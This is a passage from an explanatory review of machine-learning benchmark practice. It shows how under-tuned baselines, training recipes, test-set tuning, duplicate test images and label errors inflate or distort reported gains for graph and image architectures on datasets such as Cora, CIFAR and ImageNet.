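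Whether it is fair to add these components to the baseline depends on the claim being tested. A test of how good the 2016 network was should leave them out. But papers on graph transformers usually claim that attention to all nodes is what raises the score. Transformers typically also contain residual connections, normalization and two-layer networks, and many contain layers that average over neighbors, as GCN does. If the baseline lacks these parts, the gap between the two models measures their effect together with that of attention. Adding them to the baseline leaves attention as the main remaining difference.

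Kipf and Welling already tried residual connections in their original GCN paper. Still, authors should state which components a baseline includes, because "GCN" in a results table can refer to networks whose scores differ by almost 50 points.

### New designs that keep their lead

Some newer architectures stay ahead after researchers tune the baselines. Polynormer is the one transformer that Luo and colleagues could not match. On Roman-Empire it scores 92.7% against 91.3% for the tuned GCN, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2 over five runs. The gap is about five standard errors, too large for random seeds to explain. But in an appendix, Luo and colleagues report earlier experiments in which the final prediction could use the outputs of all layers instead of only the last. GraphSAGE with this option scored 92.2%, which reduces Polynormer's lead to half a point, within the range of variation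 between runs.

On CLUSTER, where models have to find communities in artificial graphs, the transformer GRIT scores 80.0% against 79.1% for the best retuned network. The standard deviations are below 0.3 points and both models have at most about 500,000 weights, so random seeds and model size probably don't explain the gap. On ZINC, a dataset of small molecules, the transformer TIGT has an error of 0.057 against 0.065 for GIN. On PCQM4Mv2, the transformer with the lowest error also has fewer weights than the retuned GINE, 16.8 million against 22.7 million.

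The baselines in these comparisons had just been retuned, often over thousands of possible configurations, while most of the transformers' scores came from their original papers. Retuning the transformers too could widen these leads and would be unlikely to reverse them. But the leads are small compared with those in the original papers. On ZINC, GIN's copied error was about nine times TIGT's, but only 14% higher after retuning.

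On the citation graphs, APPNP is the clearest case of a lead that remained after the baseline was tuned. It scored one point higher on PubMed than Klicpera and colleagues' tuned GCN. In PGL's runs on the Planetoid split, its PubMed lead over GCN is almost the same, 80.3% to 79.4%. Its lead on Cora is 3.9 points, but each model used its own settings there, so some of that margin may again come from tuning.

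## How training recipes are mistaken for architecture on CIFAR

In image classification, the equivalent of an under-tuned baseline is usually a baseline trained with an old recipe. Researchers have kept finding better ways to train image networks since ResNet appeared in 2015, and new architectures tend to be trained with the latest methods. When researchers copy the baseline's score from an older paper, the accuracy gap can include several years of improvements in training.

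The same network's accuracy can vary a lot with the training recipe. ResNet-18 gets about 93% on CIFAR-10 in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), after 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. It gets 89.9% in *ResNet* (2025), after at most 30 epochs with the Adam optimizer. A new architecture that scored 91.5% would be 1.6 points above the second baseline but about 1.5 points below the first. In the 2025 experiment, the shortcuts that define a ResNet added 3.9 points, not much more than the gap of about three points between the two recipes.

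### What the ingredients are worth

Many CIFAR recipes alter the training images more drastically than random crops and flips do. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. AutoAugment applies distortions that an automatic search picked for the dataset. Most recipes also include weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero at each step, and many add weight averaging, which tests the model with a running average of its weights instead of their final values.

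The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) suggested that improving parts of the training recipe might raise CIFAR-10 scores more than the better architectures researchers were finding at the time. Few studies measure the effect of each part separately on CIFAR, because most leave crops and flips on throughout and change several other parts together.

For training length, Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, give test errors for four networks on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs the errors were between 7.5% and 8.4%, and after 600 epochs between 2.8% and 3.1%. The network that was best at 100 epochs was the worst at 600. (The first set of figures may come from partway through the long runs, when the learning rate was still high. A schedule planned for 100 epochs would then have lost less.)

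Pretraining can matter just as much. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, trained the small network EfficientNet-B0 from random weights for up to 100 epochs. Its accuracy was 3.3 points lower than the pretrained version's on CIFAR-10 and 10.1 points lower on CIFAR-100, even though the pretrained version needed only about a fifth of the training time. Each figure comes from one run, but both gaps are far larger than the usual variation between seeds.

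Even a small change to one regularizer can produce a publishable gain. In *Dropout Universality* (2026), a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 averages 48.61% accuracy over ten seeds with uniform dropout and 49.27% with linearly decreasing dropout of the same average strength. Similarly, Du reports a 1.8-point gain over three seeds from label smoothing.

CIFAR papers use different input resolutions, which is easy to overlook. Shahriar enlarges the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 to suit the networks' pretrained weights, and points out that this adds computation but no detail. *FBNetV3* (Dai, Wan and colleagues, 2020) kept the images at 32 by 32 for its smallest models and noted that the original EfficientNet work had used 224. Two CIFAR-10 scores for the same network may therefore come from inputs that differ 49-fold in pixel count.

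### Searched architectures against random ones

Neural architecture search uses an algorithm to look for the most accurate network in a search space, which is a set of possible architectures defined by researchers. A popular search space comes from a method called DARTS. Its networks are stacked copies of small blocks called cells, and the algorithm picks one of eight operations for each connection inside a cell.

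The score of a network found by architecture search depends on the search space and the training recipe as well as the search method. To isolate the effect of the search method, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019, a different group from the Yang and colleagues who introduced the Planetoid split) compared eight methods with random sampling on five image datasets in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. For each method, they trained eight architectures it had found and eight drawn at random from the same search space, all with that method's own recipe.

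On CIFAR-10, the best of the eight search methods beat its random architectures by 0.69 points, and one method did worse than its random architectures. On CIFAR-100, four of the eight did worse, and the results ranged from 3.4% below the random architectures to 2.9% above them.

Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with ten different recipes. The simplest recipe used none of the recent tricks and ran for 600 epochs. The fullest ran for 1,500 epochs and added cutout, AutoAugment, random switching-off of paths, an extra classifier partway through the network and more channels per layer. Accuracy rose by over three points from the simplest recipe to the fullest, more than four times the best gain from search. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result. The recipe doesn't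 account for all of the three points, though, because adding channels widens the network, which is a change of architecture.

Architecture did have some effect. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with one recipe. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%. When they trained 32 architectures a second time with a new seed, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. That implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.12 points, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214. The standard deviation due to architecture was therefore about 0.2 points. Even so, about one pair of architectures in four swapped places in the ranking with the new seed.

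Comparing a method with the average random architecture is a lenient test. Random search, which tries many architectures and keeps the best, is harder to beat, and Li and Talwalkar found that earlier papers had given it very little computation. One tried a single random architecture and another tried 24. Li and Talwalkar tried over 700 by stopping the unpromising ones early. They also tested a faster version in which all candidates share one set of weights. The errors below are averages over repeated training runs on CIFAR-10:

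| How the researchers chose the architecture | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Random search, 24 architectures, published with DARTS | 3.29 |
| Random search, over 700 architectures | 3.03 |
| Random search with shared weights, average of six searches | 2.92 |
| DARTS, published | 2.76 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 |

Against better random baselines, DARTS leads by 14 test images instead of 53. Some of that lead may be real, since all six searches with shared weights had error rates between 2.85% and 3.00%, worse than DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also describe scoring candidates on the test set, which probably makes the shared-weights result look slightly too good.

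### A tuned standard network on small image sets

The recipe matters even more when there are few training images. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated eight methods designed for small datasets. It used six datasets, ranging from photographs to satellite images and medieval handwriting, most with about 50 training images per class. Some of the methods change the loss function. Others, such as Harmonic Networks, change the architecture. Harmonic Networks combine preset filters using learned weights.

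The baseline was a standard residual network with the ordinary loss. For every method and dataset, Brigato and colleagues searched over learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any method-specific settings, using 100 or 250 trials on validation data. The baseline averaged 67.9% over the six datasets. Of the eight other methods, only Harmonic Networks did better, at 68.7%, and none of the rest got above 65%.

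On 500 CIFAR-10 training images, the tuned baseline came first with 58.2%. The same network with a common default learning rate and weight decay got about 46%. Earlier papers had compared their methods with baselines much like that one:

| Method, 500 CIFAR-10 images | Gain over baseline, as published | Gain over tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | about +8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks | about +6 | −1.7 |

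The methods scored 0.5 and 2 points lower than in the original papers, while the baselines scored 12 and 6 points higher. The comparison is inexact because each paper drew its own 500 images and Brigato and colleagues used a slightly harder test set. A follow-up, *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), found that one of ten specialized methods beat the tuned baseline and that the methods had not clearly improved over the years.

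Tuning weight decay would probably have a much smaller effect with the full 50,000 training images. A network trained on only 500 images overfits easily and needs far more regularization than the usual defaults provide.

### Better-controlled evidence from ImageNet

The most careful studies of training recipes use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 images that researchers usually use as the test set. The effects of a recipe may be larger or smaller on CIFAR.

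Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, left the layers of a ResNet-50 alone and improved only its training. Accuracy rose from 76.1% with the standard recipe of the PyTorch library to 80.4% with 600 epochs, stronger augmentation, a different loss and a different optimizer. The standard deviation over 100 seeds was about 0.1 points, so luck can't explain the difference. EfficientNet-B2, a design from 2019, had a published accuracy of 80.1%, which looks like a 4-point advantage over ResNet-50. With the new recipe, both networks score 80.4%. (EfficientNet-B2 has about a third as many weights, so it keeps an advantage in size.)

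Most of the gain disappeared when Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained networks on CIFAR. Networks pretrained with the old and new ImageNet recipes reached 98.2% and 98.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 86.6% and 86.9% on CIFAR-100.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, added ingredients one at a time to a 200-layer ResNet. The last two steps change the architecture, and the others change the training:

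| Step | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, 90 epochs | 79.0 | |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3 | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs | 78.8 | −0.5 |
| Weight averaging | 79.1 | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 80.4 | +1.3 |
| Random skipping of layers | 80.6 | +0.2 |
| RandAugment (random image distortions) | 81.0 | +0.4 |
| Dropout before the classifier | 80.7 | −0.3 |
| Lower weight decay | 82.2 | +1.5 |
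| Squeeze-and-excitation (reweighting of channels) | 82.9 | +0.7 |
| ResNet-D (changes to the first layers and to downsampling) | 83.4 | +0.5 |

Training accounts for 3.2 of the 4.4 points, but the gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes were added. Before the regularizers were in place, longer training made the network overfit and lowered its accuracy. Dropout also hurt until Bello and colleagues reduced the weight decay. In a separate test on ResNet-50, reducing weight decay lowered accuracy by 1.0 point without other regularizers and raised it by 0.5 points with three of them.

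Dai and colleagues searched automatically for a good training recipe for one recent network and raised its accuracy by 0.8 points. The same recipe added between 3.0 and 3.8 points to four ResNets and 5.7 to AlexNet, a network from 2012. Older networks probably gained more because their original recipes were older. A ResNet-50 with the new recipe beat a ResNet-152 with the old one by 0.9 points, despite having a third as many layers. In another test, weight averaging alone raised the accuracy of their largest network from 80.9% to 82.3%, a much bigger effect than in the table above.

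### Separating architecture from recipe

Training both architectures with both recipes separates the two effects. Here is an invented example for CIFAR-10, in percent:

| | Old recipe | New recipe | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 93.0 | 95.6 | 2.6 |
| New architecture | 93.4 | 96.2 | 2.8 |
| Gain from architecture | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

Authors who train the new architecture with the new recipe and copy the old baseline's score would report a gain of 3.2 points, from 93.0 to 96.2. The architecture contributes 0.4 or 0.6 points of that gain, depending on the recipe, for an average of 0.5. The recipe contributes the other 2.7 on average. The difference between 0.6 and 0.4 is the interaction, which measures how much the architecture's contribution depends on the recipe. The copied comparison uses only two of the four scores, and separating the two contributions requires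 the other two as well.

The interaction between architecture and training recipe is harder to measure than the average architecture effect. Suppose two architectures are each trained once with each of two recipes, and a single run has a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The standard error is then 0.25 points for the average architecture effect and 0.5 points for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the architecture effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

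Measured interactions between recipe and architecture can be large. For each pair of architectures, the next table shows the second one's lead over the first, in points, under two recipes. The ImageNet rows come from Dai and colleagues and Wightman and colleagues. The CIFAR rows come from Shahriar, who trained two small networks from random weights (first recipe) and from pretrained weights (second recipe). DeiT-S is a vision transformer with about as many weights as ResNet-50.

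| Architectures | Dataset | Lead, first recipe | Lead, second recipe | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 widened, ResNet-18 deepened | ImageNet | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S | ImageNet | −0.3 | +1.2 | 1.5 |
| FBNetV3-B, FBNetV3-E | ImageNet | +1.0 | +2.8 | 1.8 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MobileNetV4-Conv-S | CIFAR-10 | −2.55 | −0.16 | 2.39 |
| MobileNetV3-Small, MobileNetV4-Conv-S | CIFAR-100 | −1.76 | −0.53 | 1.23 |

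In the first two rows, the recipe determines which architecture is more accurate. On CIFAR, the newer MobileNetV4 is less accurate than MobileNetV3 every time, although it does three times as much arithmetic. The recipe changes only the size of the gap, from 16 test images to 255 on CIFAR-10. Shahriar ran each setting once and trained for at most 20 epochs, which may be too short for the larger network. The pretrained weights came from different sources and were trained with different recipes, so the second-recipe column does not isolate the effect of architecture.

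An experiment with one vision transformer suggests how a training recipe can change the apparent benefit of an architecture. Convolutional networks process small neighborhoods of an image by design, while a transformer has to learn to do so. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained the same small transformer on CIFAR-100 with a basic recipe and with a modern one that added AutoAugment, CutMix and label smoothing. They measured the average attention distance of each head as a fraction of the image's diagonal. In the most local head, this distance fell from 0.316 with the basic recipe to 0.008 with the modern one. When they tested the ingredients separately, they found that CutMix caused the drop. The most local head's distance was 0.024 or less in every version with CutMix and 0.21 or more in every version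 without it. A new architecture with built-in local attention might therefore beat this transformer by a lot under the basic recipe and by little under the modern one.

### When one shared recipe is unfair

Because of these interactions, training every architecture with the same recipe may not make the comparison fair either. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best recipe for one architecture need not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can favor one of them. The 600-epoch recipe they tuned for ResNet-50 raised ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 82.0%, but the transformer ViT-B reached only 80.4% with it, below its published 81.8%, and EfficientNet-B4 reached 81.6%, below its published 82.9%. Dai and colleagues noticed that smaller networks tend to do better with less regularization. FBNetV3-B lost 1.3 points when they trained it with the recipe for the larger FBNetV3-E.

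The alternative is to train each architecture with the best recipe one can find for it. Wightman and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, using 300 epochs and the same batch size for both, and got 79.9% and 80.4% accuracy. DeiT-S led by 0.5 points, whereas it led by 1.2 points when both models used its recipe and trailed by 0.3 points when both used ResNet-50's.

Which of the three numbers is relevant depends on the reader's purpose. Someone replacing one kind of layer in an existing training pipeline needs the comparison under that pipeline's recipe, while someone who will choose a network and then tune its training needs the 0.5, although using separate recipes brings back the problem of unequal tuning budgets.

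### Whether a CIFAR ranking carries over

Even a fair comparison on CIFAR may not predict which architecture is better on other images. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann, 2021) trained 500 randomly drawn convolutional networks that needed similar amounts of computation from scratch on nine datasets, to check whether the networks with low errors on ImageNet also had low errors on the other datasets.

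Networks that ranked high on CIFAR-100 generally ranked high on ImageNet too, with a medium positive correlation. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was slightly negative, so a good ranking there was almost no help in predicting the ranking on ImageNet. Rankings on CIFAR-100 also matched those on photographs of coral reefs and of skin lesions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 in each case. The number of classes seems to be part of the reason. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to 100 random classes, the ranking of the networks barely changed, but with two classes it was practically unrelated to the original.

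The study trained its 500 networks with a basic recipe, using only flips and crops for augmentation and just 10 epochs on ImageNet and 30 on CIFAR. Since the recipe can change how architectures rank, the correlations might look different with longer training and stronger augmentation. The networks were also random designs, whereas papers usually compare a few carefully built ones. Fregonara and colleagues note that rankings hold up on newly collected CIFAR-10 test images. However, those images show the same ten classes at the same tiny size.

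Gains on CIFAR only sometimes carry over to other datasets. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of architecture search methods, CNAS had the largest relative gain over random architectures on CIFAR-10 but did worse than them on the other four datasets. PDARTS beat them on all five. In Shahriar's comparison of nine pretrained networks, EfficientNetV2-S came first on both CIFAR datasets, but RepViT-M1.0 beat it by 1.1 points on Tiny ImageNet. MobileNetV3-Small stayed ahead of MobileNetV4-Conv-S on all three datasets, with and without pretraining.

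## Tuning on the test set, reusing it, and the faults in it

Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new examples only if nobody used the test examples to make choices about the model. On small benchmarks, people often do. Some test examples also have near-copies in the training set or wrong labels. Measurements on CIFAR-10 show that these problems typically change a score by a few tenths of a percentage point, and models whose scores differ clearly usually keep their order.

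### How selection on test data happens

The simplest kind of test selection is to measure test accuracy after every epoch and report the highest value. Accuracy varies from epoch to epoch even after a network has stopped improving. If the last part of training yields ten roughly independent readings with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest will be about 0.15 points above their mean. Fregonara and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps the epoch with the highest accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, which the field treats as its test set. They did not measure how much this raises the reported accuracy.

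Researchers can also choose hyperparameters by test accuracy, which is tempting on CIFAR because it has no official validation set. The winning configuration scores highest partly by luck, as it would on validation data. The chosen network may be as good as the one they would have chosen with validation data, but luck inflates its reported accuracy.

A field can select designs on a test set even if every author tunes on validation data. After hundreds of papers, the surviving CIFAR designs may suit the quirks of the 10,000 test images, just as graph designs may suit the Planetoid split. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and theory suggests that years of reuse should produce a measurable amount of it.

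### What choosing hyperparameters on test data adds

Fregonara and colleagues tested this with a paired design. For each of eight CIFAR-10 architectures they repeated these steps 30 times:

1. Pool all 60,000 images and draw 60,000 from the pool with replacement as the training set. About 37% of the images never come up. Half of those become the validation set and half the test set, about 11,000 images each.
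2. Draw 30 random configurations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum, number of training steps and seed for the initial weights.
3. Train one network per configuration and record its accuracy on both held-out sets.
4. Pick the network with the best validation accuracy and the network with the best test accuracy, and compare the test accuracies of the two.

Both picks come from the same 30 trained networks, so only the selection rule differs. The difference can't be negative, since no network in the pool beats the one with the best test accuracy. The experiment took 7,200 trained networks and gave these averages, in percent:

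| Architecture | Chosen on validation data | Chosen on test data | Inflation (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake | 95.36 | 95.47 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | 94.68 | 94.79 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.43 | 94.51 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.74 | 93.81 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.61 | 93.73 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| VGG, 15 layers | 93.58 | 93.71 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
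| ResNet-32 | 93.10 | 93.25 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-20 | 92.34 | 92.52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The inflation averages 0.12 points, or about 12 images on the official test set, which is roughly half the standard deviation between runs. It was exactly zero in 116 of the 240 repetitions, nearly always because both rules had picked the same network. A bad learning rate lowers accuracy by far more than 0.1 points, so mostly the same configurations do well on validation and test data. The seed was one of the tuned settings but accounted for only 16% of the effect that Fregonara and colleagues could assign to single settings, so lucky seeds don't fully explain the inflation.

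The gain from choosing networks on test data did not carry over to other images. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images, the networks chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%.

Choosing the configuration directly on those 2,000 images inflated accuracy by 0.4 points, more than three times as much. The standard error of a single accuracy is also a little over three times as large on those images. Roughly the same relation holds for the study's other four benchmarks, three language tasks and a set of artificial one-dimensional signals, which have test sets of about 500 to 1,800 examples. On all five benchmarks, picking the best of 30 configurations on test data added between half a standard error and one standard error on average.

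If Cora behaves similarly, test-tuning would add 0.6 to 1.2 points, which is half to one standard error of a single accuracy. This extrapolates from images, signals and text to a graph, and the real figure depends on how much the configurations differ. But it suggests that test-tuning, which matters little on CIFAR-10, could produce a gain on a citation graph as large as many published ones.

### One test-tuned model among validation-tuned ones

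When Fregonara and colleagues chose hyperparameters on test data for all eight architectures, the ranking by average accuracy did not change. The architectures gained similar amounts, so most of the inflation canceled out in comparisons. Within a single repetition, tuning on test data reordered an average of one of the 28 pairs of architectures. Moving to another repetition without tuning on test data reordered 2.5 pairs.

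When only one model is tuned on the test set, its inflated score can move it ahead of its rivals. VGG scores 93.58%, just below ResNet-44's 93.61%, when both are tuned on validation data. Tuning VGG alone on the test set raises its score to 93.71% and puts it ahead. Across all five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival when they alone were tuned on the test set. A paper gives its new architecture the same advantage when it tunes only that architecture on the test set and copies baseline scores from papers that used validation data. Fregonara and colleagues also cite an audit of drug-property leaderboards in which one model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks.

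Two models tuned on the test set are comparable only if they received about the same amount of tuning. The best score from 500 configurations owes more to luck than the best from 30, so test-tuning and unequal tuning budgets make each other worse. Fregonara and colleagues used the same 30 random configurations per repetition for both rules and gave every architecture the same budget. They warn that methods which use earlier scores to choose what to try next, including tuning by hand, might inflate accuracy more than random search.

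The unchanged CIFAR-10 ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. Neighboring architectures are 0.43 points apart on average, several times the inflation, so they were unlikely to swap places. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the other four benchmarks, where test-tuning every model swapped only two adjacent pairs. The only very close CIFAR-10 pair, ResNet-44 and VGG, kept its order by 0.02 points, which is a tie under either rule. The experiment therefore supports test-tuned rankings of models that are half a point apart, but it provides little evidence about an architecture that leads by 0.1 points.

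### A second test set for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 to look for adaptive overfitting by the whole field, and tested 30 models on it in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). Their 2019 study extended the comparison to 34 models.

CIFAR-10 is a hand-picked part of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures gathered by typing nouns into search engines. To build a new test set, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and listed the 25 most common nouns in each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. The nouns matter because the classes have odd contents. The most common noun for airplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the original student annotators and selected about 9,000 candidates, and another removed unclear images. From the rest they sampled 2,000 with the same mix of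 nouns as CIFAR-10 and threw out near-copies of original images. Nobody ran a classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 2.9 to 15.4 points. But the newest and most accurate models lost the least. If years of selection had inflated their scores, they should have lost the most. A straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

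Each point gained on the original test set therefore went with about 1.7 points on the new one (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76).

A slope above 1 might seem to mean that newer models cope better with unfamiliar images, but a simpler explanation is enough. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer rises with skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution and the new images are harder by a constant amount, every classifier moves down by the same distance on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The same step costs few points near 100% and many points near 85%. A single step of 0.46 reproduces the measured scores closely, in percent:

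| Model | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Predicted by one step of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| Early convolutional network (cuda-convnet) | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 69.4 |

Recht and colleagues think slightly harder images are the most likely cause of the drop, though they don't claim that this is the true mechanism. The new images apparently aren't harder for people. Nine graduate students labeled the images that were hardest for models in each set and scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

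The slope doesn't rule out that accuracy was inflated equally for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. In another experiment, they repeatedly swapped the official test set for 10,000 of the training images and retrained three networks. If the field had adapted its designs to the official test images, accuracy should have been lower on the substitutes, but it was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on average. Near-copies among the training images could have raised those scores a little, so the evidence against this kind of inflation is only suggestive.

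*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which Fregonara and colleagues cite, also found little adaptive overfitting in Kaggle competitions. One possible reason is that a field keeps a new design only when it beats the best earlier score, so most attempts are discarded and exploit little of the test set. Another is that trained networks resemble each other, even in which images they get wrong, so there are few really different candidates to select from.

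### Whether the ranking survives for gaps of a few tenths

Researchers often cite CIFAR-10.1 as evidence that rankings on the original test set are reliable. They are, for large gaps. The published accuracies of the 34 models allow 561 pairwise comparisons, and in 25 of them the order on CIFAR-10.1 was the reverse of the original one. How often this happened depended strongly on the gap:

| Gap on the original test set | Pairs of models | Pairs in reverse order on CIFAR-10.1 |
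|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 points | 75 | 23 |
| More than 0.5 points | 486 | 2 |

In both of the larger reversals, the two models had been less than a point apart. No model moved more than four places in the ranking. Among pairs within half a point of each other, nearly a third switched order, compared with the half expected by chance.

Accuracy differences of a few tenths of a percentage point may not hold on new images. Among the six models that scored between 95.9% and 96.6% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, nine of the 15 pairs ranked in the opposite order on CIFAR-10.1. The model that ranked highest of the six on CIFAR-10.1, a PyramidNet, had ranked fourth of the six on the original set.

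These reversals don't show that the original order was wrong, because CIFAR-10.1 is too small to judge it. With 2,000 images and accuracy near 90%, the gap between two models with the usual overlap in errors has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A true lead of 0.3 points on the original images would grow to about 0.5 on the new ones, which is still less than one standard error. CIFAR-10.1 therefore can't confirm most claimed gains of a few tenths of a point, or show that selection produced them.

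A small gain on the original test set can also understate an improvement. Recht and colleagues reported in 2018 that adding cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its accuracy by 0.12 points on the original test set and by about 1.5 on the new one. Cutout is part of the training recipe, not the architecture, and 1.5 points on 2,000 images is not far beyond chance. Still, an improvement that helps on hard images can barely change accuracy on a test set where it is already 97%.

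The evidence is less reassuring for the citation graphs. Neither CIFAR-10.1 nor the Kaggle study included them, and their test sets have only 1,000 nodes, so choosing models by test accuracy can produce larger gains by chance. GAT's lead over GCN on Cora shrank in Shchur and colleagues' 100 fresh splits, which is consistent with adaptive overfitting, although their study also changed the tuning and the training procedure.

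### Near-copies of test images in the training set

A network that memorizes its training images can classify a near-copy of one without having learned anything general. *Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) describes a search for such copies in CIFAR. Barz and Denzler trained a small network, used its internal features to find the most similar training image for every test image, and had one person inspect the pairs, starting with the closest. The inspection stopped after 20 pairs in a row were different pictures.

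A pair counted as duplicates if the images were identical, came from the same photograph, or were so similar that a viewer would notice the difference only at a second glance. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 the counts were 891 and 104, or about 10%. Recht and colleagues found about 800 near-duplicates among the CIFAR-10 test images, or 8%. They checked each image's ten nearest neighbors instead of only the nearest, which probably explains part of the difference.

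ResNet-110 made no errors on the duplicated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100 it misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated images and 26.1% overall. Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, called the result ciFAIR, and tested six architectures on both versions. The table gives error rates in percent:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
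|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 11-layer network | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the models did not change on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places, but their original scores had differed by only one test image.

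Duplicates usually change the gap between two networks only slightly, because both networks tend to classify them correctly. If both networks classify a share *d* of the test set correctly, a gap of *g* points on the other images becomes (1 − *d*)·*g* on the full test set. With 10% duplicates, a true gap of one point is measured as 0.9. Duplicates create a false gap only when one network has memorized its training images better than the other. CIFAR-10 shows signs of a small effect of this kind. When the 325 duplicates are replaced, PyramidNet's lead over DenseNet falls from 0.32 points to 0.20, and its lead over Wide ResNet falls from 0.31 to 0.25. Replacing images also changes the gaps by chance, and the larger drop amounts to only twelve images, so it is weak evidence of memorization.

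Barz and Denzler also worry about which models get published. All six networks are large enough to memorize the whole training set. A smaller design that generalizes equally well but can't memorize it would have scored up to a few points lower on CIFAR-100, so its authors might never have published it. Re-evaluating published models can't detect such missing designs.

### Wrong labels in CIFAR

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mislabeled test examples in ten datasets. They used cross-validation to predict each example's label with a model that hadn't been trained on that example, and flagged examples where the model confidently predicted a different label. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged image. If fewer than three agreed that it showed the labeled object, the label counted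 as an error.

In CIFAR-10 the method flagged 275 test images, and the workers rejected the labels of 54, or 0.54% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 it flagged 2,235, and they rejected the labels of 585, or 5.85% of the test set. These rates are lower bounds, because nobody checked the unflagged images. When experts checked a sample of the unflagged images in ImageNet, the estimated share of faulty labels rose from 6% to about 20%. The workers agreed on a replacement label for only 18 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images and 318 of the 585 CIFAR-100 images.

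Wrong labels account for a small part of an ordinary network's errors on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110 misclassifies 526 images in Barz and Denzler's runs, about ten times the 54 images with rejected labels. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested misclassifies about 160, three times the number of rejected labels. The large pretrained model DINOv3 makes about 40 errors, fewer than 54. On CIFAR-100 it makes about 400 errors, against 585 rejected labels. To score that high, a model has to reproduce some labels that most people who looked at the picture did not accept. A gap of ten or twenty images between two models this accurate is therefore weak evidence of which one recognizes objects better.

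Correcting or removing the faulty labels did not change the ranking of the 13 CIFAR-10 models or the 34 ImageNet models that Northcutt and colleagues tested. But the rankings changed a lot on just the images with a clear correction. On those ImageNet images, the top network fell to 29th and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. A likely reason is that bigger networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes and are marked correct for repeating them.

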